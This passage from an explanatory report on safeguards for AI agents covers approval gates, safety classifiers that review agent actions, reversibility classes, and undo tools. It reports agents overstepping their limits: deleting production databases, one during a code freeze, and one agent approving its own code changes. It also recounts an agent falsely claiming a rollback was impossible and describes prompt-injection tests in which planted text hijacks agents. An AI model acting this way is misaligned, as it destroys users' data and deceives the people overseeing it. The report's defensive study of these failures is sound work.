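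The 0.8% figure is also rough. Claude classified the calls one at a time and could not always tell real work from a test. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, but a later correction can often repair the harm from such an email. The data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Agents that handle payments or medical records may well take irreversible actions more often.

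### Too many requests at once

The threshold should also rise when many cases arrive together. Suppose that in the first example every minute of waiting costs 1, each review takes a minute, and 20 requests are already in the queue. Handing over another request costs 5 for the review, 2 for the reviewer's errors and 20 for the wait, so the machine should hand it over only if its own chance of error is above 27%.

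The system built by Saketos and colleagues hands over a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the price of a review plus all the delay the request would cause, including delay to later requests. It learns how reliable the model is from the reviews, which arrive late when the queue is long.

They measure its performance by its **regret**, here the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the model's accuracy from the start. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds lead to about ten times as much regret. It grows much more slowly if the model's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold. In a test with 50,000 medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered each request before the next one came, but it was essential for low regret when they were slower.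 Related theorems deal with learners that can ask a mentor before making an irreversible mistake.

Two of their assumptions are risky for an agent that can do irreversible harm: that the expert is always right, and that a system that can't hand over a decision must act on its own answer. So when the queue is full, their system acts no matter how doubtful the case is. A database agent in that position should leave the records in place.

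The backlog of requests from Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut shows how quickly a queue can grow. According to Waymo's filing with the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), some traffic lights went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

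Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says not all the stops involved dark traffic lights, so the total doesn't measure how many cars were waiting for confirmation. Some later accounts mistook the total for a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

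The delays affected people outside the cars too. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A blackout can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many operators to employ.

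Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and has since changed how they work. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the information it needs and reduces requests. SFCTA adds that Waymo has created a way to prioritize operational problems.

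Sharing one answer among many cars seems the most useful of these changes for other kinds of agents. If someone renames a database that 300 agents use, an administrator shouldn't have to explain the change 300 times. The system can group identical questions, put one of them to the administrator and send the answer to all the agents. A wrong answer then does more harm, since all 300 agents will act on it, so the administrator should spend longer on a shared question than on an ordinary one.

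## Having actions approved before they run

A hand-over rule works only if the agent notices that it is unsure. An **approval gate**, which holds an action until a person or a program allows it, also stops an agent that is confidently wrong. The approval can come from a person reviewing each action, a person reviewing the plan, fixed rules, or a second model. Most products combine these because, as Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues, high-stakes or irreversible actions need more checking than others.

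### A person approves each action

A person may know things that neither the agent nor a rule can take into account, and can stop a mistake before it does harm. But someone who has to approve dozens of harmless commands an hour stops reading them closely, which is called **approval fatigue**.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve requests out of fatigue, since a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of them if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users' attempts to avoid the requests are better evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered any Python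 script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the actions ran without an approval prompt, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever code the script contains.

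Some designers want to ask for approval less often when users nearly always give it. *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts a coding agent's independence to its user, stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans after a simulated user had approved 95% of its requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner who proposes a similar threshold for each type of action, but would always require approval for irreversible ones. This seems risky given that real users approve 97% of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving. The threshold could therefore remove checks for people who have stopped reading the requests.

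### A person approves the plan

An agent can instead describe what it intends to do and wait for approval before it starts. The user then makes one decision per task, while it is still easy to change course. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more closely, but they also often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't show how much better they are at spotting danger in plans.

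A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later. If the administrator approves "remove stale records" on Monday, that approval doesn't settle what the agent should do about the accounting program it finds on Tuesday.

Some problems can get past both kinds of approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The plan was fine, and the final request also looks fine because it sends a report to the right auditor. A plan should therefore set limits that a program can check, such as which tables the agent may change and how many records it may delete. The agent should need fresh approval to exceed them.

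The agent must also be unable to approve its own work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. An agent using the technical lead's account had submitted the only approval for 71 of 263 changes.

### Fixed rules

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying deny rules first, then allow rules, and asking a person about any action that neither covers. That order prevents a broad permission from overriding a prohibition. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, similarly lets its agents read logs and work on the user's project files, but requires the user's confirmation for riskier changes elsewhere and for every job the agents submit.

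Fixed rules take little compute and are predictable, and the agent can't change them by arguing. Deny rules in Claude Code apply even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The PocketOS agent had only a written instruction against destructive commands, which the model could disregard. But rules usually check how a command is written rather than what it does. A rule that blocks a database's delete command won't catch a script that deletes the same records, and it can't account for whether anyone still needs them.

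*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested rules about consequences. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions, while people who had first set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked only 40%. The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The size of the gap is uncertain, because nothing real was at stake and Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. It does seem clear that setting a rule to "ask" doesn't reduce the number of decisions a user has to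 make.

### A second model decides

A model can judge an action in context, which a fixed rule can't do, and it doesn't get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a **classifier**, here a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, replaces most of the user's approvals. The March 2026 version that Anthropic describes works as follows:

1. Fixed rules let the easy cases through. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those edits later. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.
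2. Everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own explanations, which might sway it, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.
3. In the first stage, the classifier gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
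5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and asks the user. If no user is connected, it ends the run.

If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier's restricted input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

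The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, because it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. A designer might reasonably prefer the first stage alone for a tool whose actions are mostly irreversible.

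The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. About nine of those were missed, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated vague consent as permission for a drastic act. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In the database case, it could likewise take "tidy up the old customers" as permission to delete 40,000 records. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate when they deliberately left the scope or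 risk of requests unclear. They attribute the higher rate to a different workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic compared the classifier with people in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

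The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

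These results call for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking yes. An administrator looking at her own company's database would presumably be more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who get through 50 requests may simply work faster.

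Even if people protecting their own systems caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users who chose different modes may have been doing different work. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI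 agents, wants more independent confirmation of these results.

Auto mode has since become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. In its August announcement, Anthropic still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article, describes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who already checks each tool call by hand when working on such systems. Users at two other companies want to personally approve the agent's messages to other people.

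### Reviewers in other products

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, its programming agent, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no review. A second model reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

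The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test, close to Anthropic's 89%, though the two tests used different cases. In the Trajectory Labs tests, planted instructions succeeded against a Codex agent 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer. This drop is probably better evidence of a reviewer's benefit than Claude's perfect score, because the Codex agent was much easier to hijack. OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer after those tests.

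The companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, explains that Cursor's reviewer can open files because a command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Anthropic's March version could judge a script that the agent had written during the session, but could not read one that was already there. However, a reviewer that reads more is also more exposed to planted text, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead theirs.

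Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures indicate how convenient the reviewer is, but its safety cannot be judged from them because Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose agents at a company propose 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The reported rates would give roughly these results:

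| Check | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average of the August study | 1.4 | 8.6 | up to 300 |
| Person after 50 requests | 0.5 | 9.5 | up to 300 |
| Classifier, first stage only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, both stages, March figures | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Classifier, August catch rate | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40 |

These rates come from different tests. The catch rates for people come from the staged study, while the 300 is the 3% of requests that users reject in ordinary use, for any reason. The classifier's false-alarm rate comes from employees' work, and it applies to the last row only if the August version raised as few false alarms as the March one.

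When danger is this rare, most alarms are false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. In March, the full classifier would have blocked about 48 actions, only eight of them dangerous. The false alarms do little harm if the agent can usually find another method. If the company instead sends all 48 actions to an administrator, she will soon learn that most are harmless and may start approving them by habit. In one of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven overreaching actions to people, who approved 46% of them.

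If the agents take 10,000 such actions every day, a miss rate of 17% lets through about 12 dangerous actions a week.

### Designing the request

The content of an approval request can greatly affect how often people approve unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues tested four request designs on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. With only a short description of the action, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when they saw the exact details of the command, and to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth design linked the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and the approval rate was 24.2%.

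The data don't rule out that the third and fourth designs work equally well. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be if only one in a thousand were. The fuller designs also took longer to read, with the median decision taking 16 seconds for the short description and 33 for the linked statement. At those speeds, reviewing all 10,000 actions in the example would take 45 hours with the short description, while reviewing only the classifier's 48 alarms with the linked statement would take less than half an hour.

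In the database case, a good request would include the original instruction word for word, the number of records the command would delete (40,000), a warning that an accounting program seems to read some of them, and whether anyone can restore them. These facts should come from a program that records what the agent has done, because the agent's own description may repeat its mistake.

Grouping requests leaves people more time for each one. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a coding agent works on a private copy of the files and asks for approval once, before its changes reach the real ones. This cut the number of requests by about 94% in a test of 50 tasks. The test assumed that each approval takes five seconds, which seems far too short for checking a whole task's changes. The method also works only for actions that can be held in a copy, which excludes sending an email. A group should contain actions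 with similar consequences, so that approving 30 harmless edits doesn't also approve a deletion.

If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not run. Claude Code has a mode for unattended use that denies nearly everything that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI's reviewer reports a timeout separately from a denial, so the agent doesn't conclude that an action is unsafe just because no answer came. The agent can then continue work that doesn't depend on the answer and leave the open requests for someone to review all at once in the morning.

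The agent should get approval for the whole deletion before it removes the first record, so that it doesn't stop halfway when auto mode ends an unattended run. Approvals should also expire. If the administrator approves Monday's request on Thursday, the gate should check that the command would still delete the same 40,000 records before letting it run.

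## Finding out which actions can be undone, and making more of them so

An approval gate will sometimes let a dangerous action through. The damage is much smaller if somebody can undo the action, so a designer should find out which of an agent's actions can be undone and, where possible, change the tools so that more of them can be.

### When an action can be undone exactly

Under Waghmare and Sufi's test, a change can be exactly undone only if the earlier state was recorded, an actor is able to restore it, and no outsider has seen or used the changed state. Suppose an agent changes a price from 10 to 12 dollars in a private draft of a price list. If it saved the old draft and may edit the file, it can restore everything. If the company has published the list and a customer has paid 12 dollars, changing the price back doesn't refund the customer's extra two dollars. A log entry showing the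 old price meets the first condition, but it doesn't give anyone permission to change the price back.

A sent message fails the third condition even if the agent deletes it. Suppose an agent emails a customer's account details to the wrong address and then deletes the message from the mail server. The mailbox looks exactly as it did before, but the recipient may have read, copied or shared the details. A correction would repair most of the harm if the message had contained a wrong delivery date, but there is no comparable remedy for a disclosed secret.

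Some actions reveal information to outsiders as a side effect, such as editing a shared document when each edit automatically sends its followers a notification. Waghmare and Sufi classify these actions by whether someone can restore the document, without counting the notification. They admit that people could disagree with this, and a designer whose documents contain confidential material should probably be stricter.

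### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a rule for how freely the agent may act in each. The examples apply their definitions to ordinary office work.

| Class | Condition | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Count the records that nobody has touched for seven years |
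| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a hotel room with a 20-dollar cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access to the database |
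| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | Email customer records to an outside auditor; delete records that have no backup |

All changes to access belong in R3, even if one click would reverse them, presumably because people may be unable to work before access is restored. The PocketOS deletion turned out to be R3, because Railway recovered the data, but the agent should have treated it as R4.

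The classes describe only how recoverable an action is, so a designer needs a separate estimate of its harm. Booking 500 hotel rooms by mistake is still R2, while sending a customer a harmless thank-you note is R4.

The same tool can perform actions in different classes. Waghmare and Sufi's software gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, then applies rules that lower the class for specific narrower uses. These rules should match known safe forms of a command, because searching for dangerous words is unreliable. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4.

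A designer can also lower an action to R1 by having the system save the prior state first. If the save fails, the action keeps its original class. Saving a file can't justify lowering the class of a payment or a disclosure.

### What the tests found

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They labelled 333 of the tools R0. Of the other 203, which change something, 115 are R4 and only 49 are R1 or R2. These labels are drafts that the team prepared with AI assistance.

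The protocol lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but it has no mark for actions that someone can compensate for. The team converted these marks into classes for the 481 tools where it could compare them with the registry's labels, and 118 differed. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

To see how the classes would work in an approval gate, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, and 1,209 were harmless. The hijacking succeeded in 47 runs, and the team could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. A gate based on the classes held all 29 actions for approval, while a simpler rule requiring approval for any change held 18.

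The difference came entirely from how the gate treats web pages. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the gate also holds requests to unfamiliar websites, since a request can carry data out. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, the gate held the same 18 actions as the simpler rule. The result therefore supports watching for data leaks through tools that appear only to read. It provides little evidence that sorting the other actions into five classes stops more attacks.

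The classes also didn't reduce interruptions. On the harmless runs, the gate triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895, about 1.6 per run in both cases. Saving files before the agent changed them removed only one of those requests, because almost all the file changes that qualified were in the hijacked runs.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, and only 75 of his ratings matched the registry. He chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six. Of the 31 tools labeled R1 in the registry, he agreed on only one. This is worrying because R1 is the class that lets an agent make changes without asking first. The review also wasn't independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools.

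Even a correct label may not cover every situation. The team closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and tried to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three recovered text from a richer editor. A designer should therefore test the undo in the agent's working environment rather than rely on the tool's name.

None of these tests involved a live deployment. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the held actions or what the agent would have done next, so it remains unknown whether the classes reduce harm.

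### Searching for a way back, and counting the tools that have one

A program can look for a sequence of actions that would reverse a given action, instead of assigning each action a fixed class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handwritten list of which tools undo which others. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR works backwards through the proposed steps and looks for an inverse of each.

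Each inverse gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, which is how confident the list's author is in that entry. An inverse that works only under a certain condition, such as a cancellation window still being open, scores 0 if the condition doesn't hold. An inverse that leaves a loss scores *w* × (1 − loss), and an irreversible step scores 0. The plan's score is the lowest score among its steps.

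Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's seat and buy a baggage allowance. Changing the seat back scores 1. Refunding the allowance loses a small fee, so with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. The whole plan therefore scores 0.855, which is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so POLAR allows it. If the plan also included sending a message to another company, it would score 0 and POLAR would refuse it.

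The tests ran six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points from starting scores of 0.28 to 0.37. On the shop tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there because they have outside effects, although customers may legitimately ask for them.

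The gains may not come from the search for inverses. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so this version refused almost every change, and its score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The weaker models may have been making so many bad changes that refusing nearly all of them helped. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, and POLAR never runs the inverse to check that it works. POLAR's main advantage seems to be that a designer can see which missing or irreversible step caused a refusal.

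Zhai and colleagues measure a whole task instead of a single plan. Their **reversibility ratio** is

ρ = (tools that change nothing or that someone can exactly undo) / (all tools available for the task).

The ratio ρ is the share of an agent's tools that only read or have an exact undo. If nine of an agent's 12 tools meet that description, its ratio is 0.75. A designer can calculate the ratio before the agent starts work and use it to compare two sets of tools. Zhai and colleagues infer that if the user changes the plan, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* of the agent's *n* actions will be hard or impossible to undo. With a ratio of 0.75, that is at least five actions in 20.

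This inference seems wrong unless the agent uses each of its tools about equally often. An agent might call its one email tool in half its steps, or never. About a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are R4, but Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' calls were irreversible. The two figures cover different tools and use different definitions, but they suggest that tool counts can be a very poor guide to what agents do. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the harm. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one that erases the company's database would score 0.95.

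The ratio can still help identify a weak set of tools, but the reversibility classes are more useful for deciding on a particular action. POLAR's search makes most sense in a small domain where somebody can list every tool's inverse and keep the list current.

### Keeping the old state for a while

Many actions are irreversible only because of how someone built the tool. A designer can often change this, starting with the cheapest method.

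A **dry run** reports what a command would do without making the change. In the database case, it might show that the command would delete 40,000 records when the administrator expected 400. It would not show that the accounting program would fail at the next audit, because that effect lies outside the database.

The designer should also confirm that the dry run changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi checked two file previews and found that the files were identical afterwards. But in their review of tools, an AI suggested rating a browser search tool as harmless because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

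In a **staged commit**, the agent prepares a change and the system applies it later unless someone cancels. A database transaction is a short version of this, a group of changes that someone can roll back until the database commits them. But the agent's tool may close the transaction before anyone can roll it back. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a small database program, that committed each change before replying to the agent. When they then asked the database to roll back, no transaction was open.

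A longer delay before a deletion takes effect, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows, gives people time to notice a mistake. If someone has a 60% chance of noticing a wrong deletion on each working day, they will catch 84% of mistakes within two working days and 99% within five. These figures assume that someone sees a list of pending deletions, because otherwise the delay only postpones the damage.

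Zhai and colleagues recommend putting irreversible steps late in a task, when the user has had more time to correct the plan. This order would have helped the agent that cancelled a flight before looking for a window seat on the next one.

**Soft deletion** hides data for a fixed period before erasing it, so that programs that still need the data report errors while it can be restored. If the company hides the old customer records for 30 days, a program that runs only for the yearly audit has about an 8% chance (30/365) of running in that time, so the company should keep the records until after the next audit. If the law requires the company to erase the data by a set date, the period must end before then, because hiding data doesn't erase it.

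A **snapshot** is a copy of the state before the agent changes it. Copying a small file takes almost no time or storage, but copying a large database before every action may be too slow. A journal that stores only what each change replaced takes less of both. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps such a journal in Git, a program that records the history of files. The agent may make changes without asking if the journal can reverse them. A second model reviews actions that the system can neither undo nor confine in advance. If the two models can't find a safer way to do the work, a person decides. Rewinding the agent restores the files in the journal, but it can't undo a web request that has already left the machine.

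### Making up for steps that have already happened

Some tasks change several systems that no single snapshot covers. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the **saga** for long database tasks. Each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent books a flight, reserves a hotel and then fails to register the traveller for a conference. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight, but the traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee. The cancellations can also fail, for instance if the hotel's website is down, so the program running the saga has to record which compensations it has completed, retry the others safely, and tell a person if any remain.

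Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a 2025 system in which a language model writes the compensating actions when it draws up the plan. This saves a programmer from writing them by hand, but the model may invent one that doesn't work. Kang and colleagues built a simplified version of SagaLLM to compare with POLAR. The simplified version raised the average task score in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and domain and lowered it in the other 11. They didn't check that it reproduces SagaLLM, so these results are weak evidence about the original.

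Results are better for repairing cloud services, where a program can measure whether a change has helped. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a group of agents to diagnose and fix faults in them. It divides a repair into limited transactions and lists the actions in each. It then uses a single number for the severity of the fault to decide whether to keep the transaction or have an "undo agent" reverse it. This is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the service worse than before, so the agents can try another.

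Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. That comparison covers the whole system, so the ability to undo failed repairs may account for only part of the gain. The method also depends on a good measure of severity, because a repair that restores the website but silently deletes old records could otherwise look like a success.

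### Restoring the agent and its surroundings together

Rewinding only an agent's context leaves it unaware of changes that remain, while restoring only its files may leave it believing in work that no longer exists. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore save both whenever the model makes a decision. The method works as follows:

1. The system records the agent's context and the changes to its working folder as a single checkpoint.
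2. When the agent gets stuck, it looks through summaries of the earlier checkpoints and picks one.
3. The agent writes a short note about what went wrong and what it learned.
4. The system restores the context and the folder to the chosen checkpoint, and adds the note to the context.
5. The agent continues from there. The system copies the results of earlier steps from its records, so it doesn't run those steps again.

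In one test, an agent had to repair a program for astronomical images and make a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that couldn't rewind was unable to recreate the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. AgentRewind went back to the point just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

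Across 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of the model GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

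Rewinding the agent's context without restoring its files was worse than not rewinding. The low score without the note suggests that agents tend to repeat failures they don't remember.

The team built the 82 tasks and chose work in which ordinary tools often destroy information, which probably favours rewinding. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each submission in the 82 tasks, a program also showed the agent the first requirement it had failed. An agent working on a company's database won't get that feedback, so it may not realise that it needs to rewind. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't undo emails, payments or changes to outside services.

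Most of the evidence for undoing agents' actions comes from controlled settings. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in production. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it.

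### When the undo erases someone else's work

Restoring a saved copy is safe only if nobody has changed the original since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files that an agent had edited and someone else had then edited. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work in all eight cases.

A simple precaution is to restore the file only if it is still exactly as the agent left it. In the same eight cases, this rule left the file alone, which protected the later work but also kept the agent's mistake. A **three-way merge** does better by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. When the agent and the other person had edited separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged so that someone could decide which version to keep.

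A similar mistake can happen in Git, which records changes as commits. An instruction to go back by one commit works correctly right after the agent's commit. But if a colleague has since added another, the instruction removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, the colleague's file stayed on the disk but was no longer in the recorded history. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. Undoing a commit also lost Git's record of an unfinished merge, although it restored the files.

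In a database, an undo can include a condition. If the agent changed a price from 10 to 12, the undo should set it back to 10 only if it is still 12. Waghmare and Sufi tried such conditional updates in SQLite, and they restored the agent's row while keeping later changes to other rows. If someone had changed the same row again, the update did nothing. Waghmare and Sufi made the changes one after another, so the tests don't show what happens if someone edits the data during the undo.

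### When a restarted agent repeats an outside effect

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether a restored agent repeats an outside effect, such as a payment, that it no longer remembers. The restored agent repeated the effect in all 10 trials, while an agent that was never restored did so in none. These results show that the problem exists, but the trials used simulated services and only one model, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

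The same thing can happen without a restore. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer 1,200 dollars, and the service does so but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost replies in 12 workflows with two small language models. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When they simply retried after a lost reply, they produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials.

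The usual remedy is an **idempotency key**, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. In the test, adding keys still left duplicates at 45.4%, because only three of the 12 services checked them. Those three produced no duplicates. Designers should therefore check that each service supports keys before relying on them. The software around the model should create the key and store it outside the state that gets restored, so that a restored agent sends the same key again.

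If a service doesn't support keys, the agent should check whether the first request succeeded before it sends another. If it can't find out, it should stop and ask. A system that restores an agent can also give it the saved reply to a completed action instead of letting it repeat the action. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), in its account of related systems, describes a tool called Crab that works this way.

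### When the agent can reach the backup

In July 2025, an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the production database of one of its users, Jason Lemkin. He had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly relates Lemkin's account that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data.

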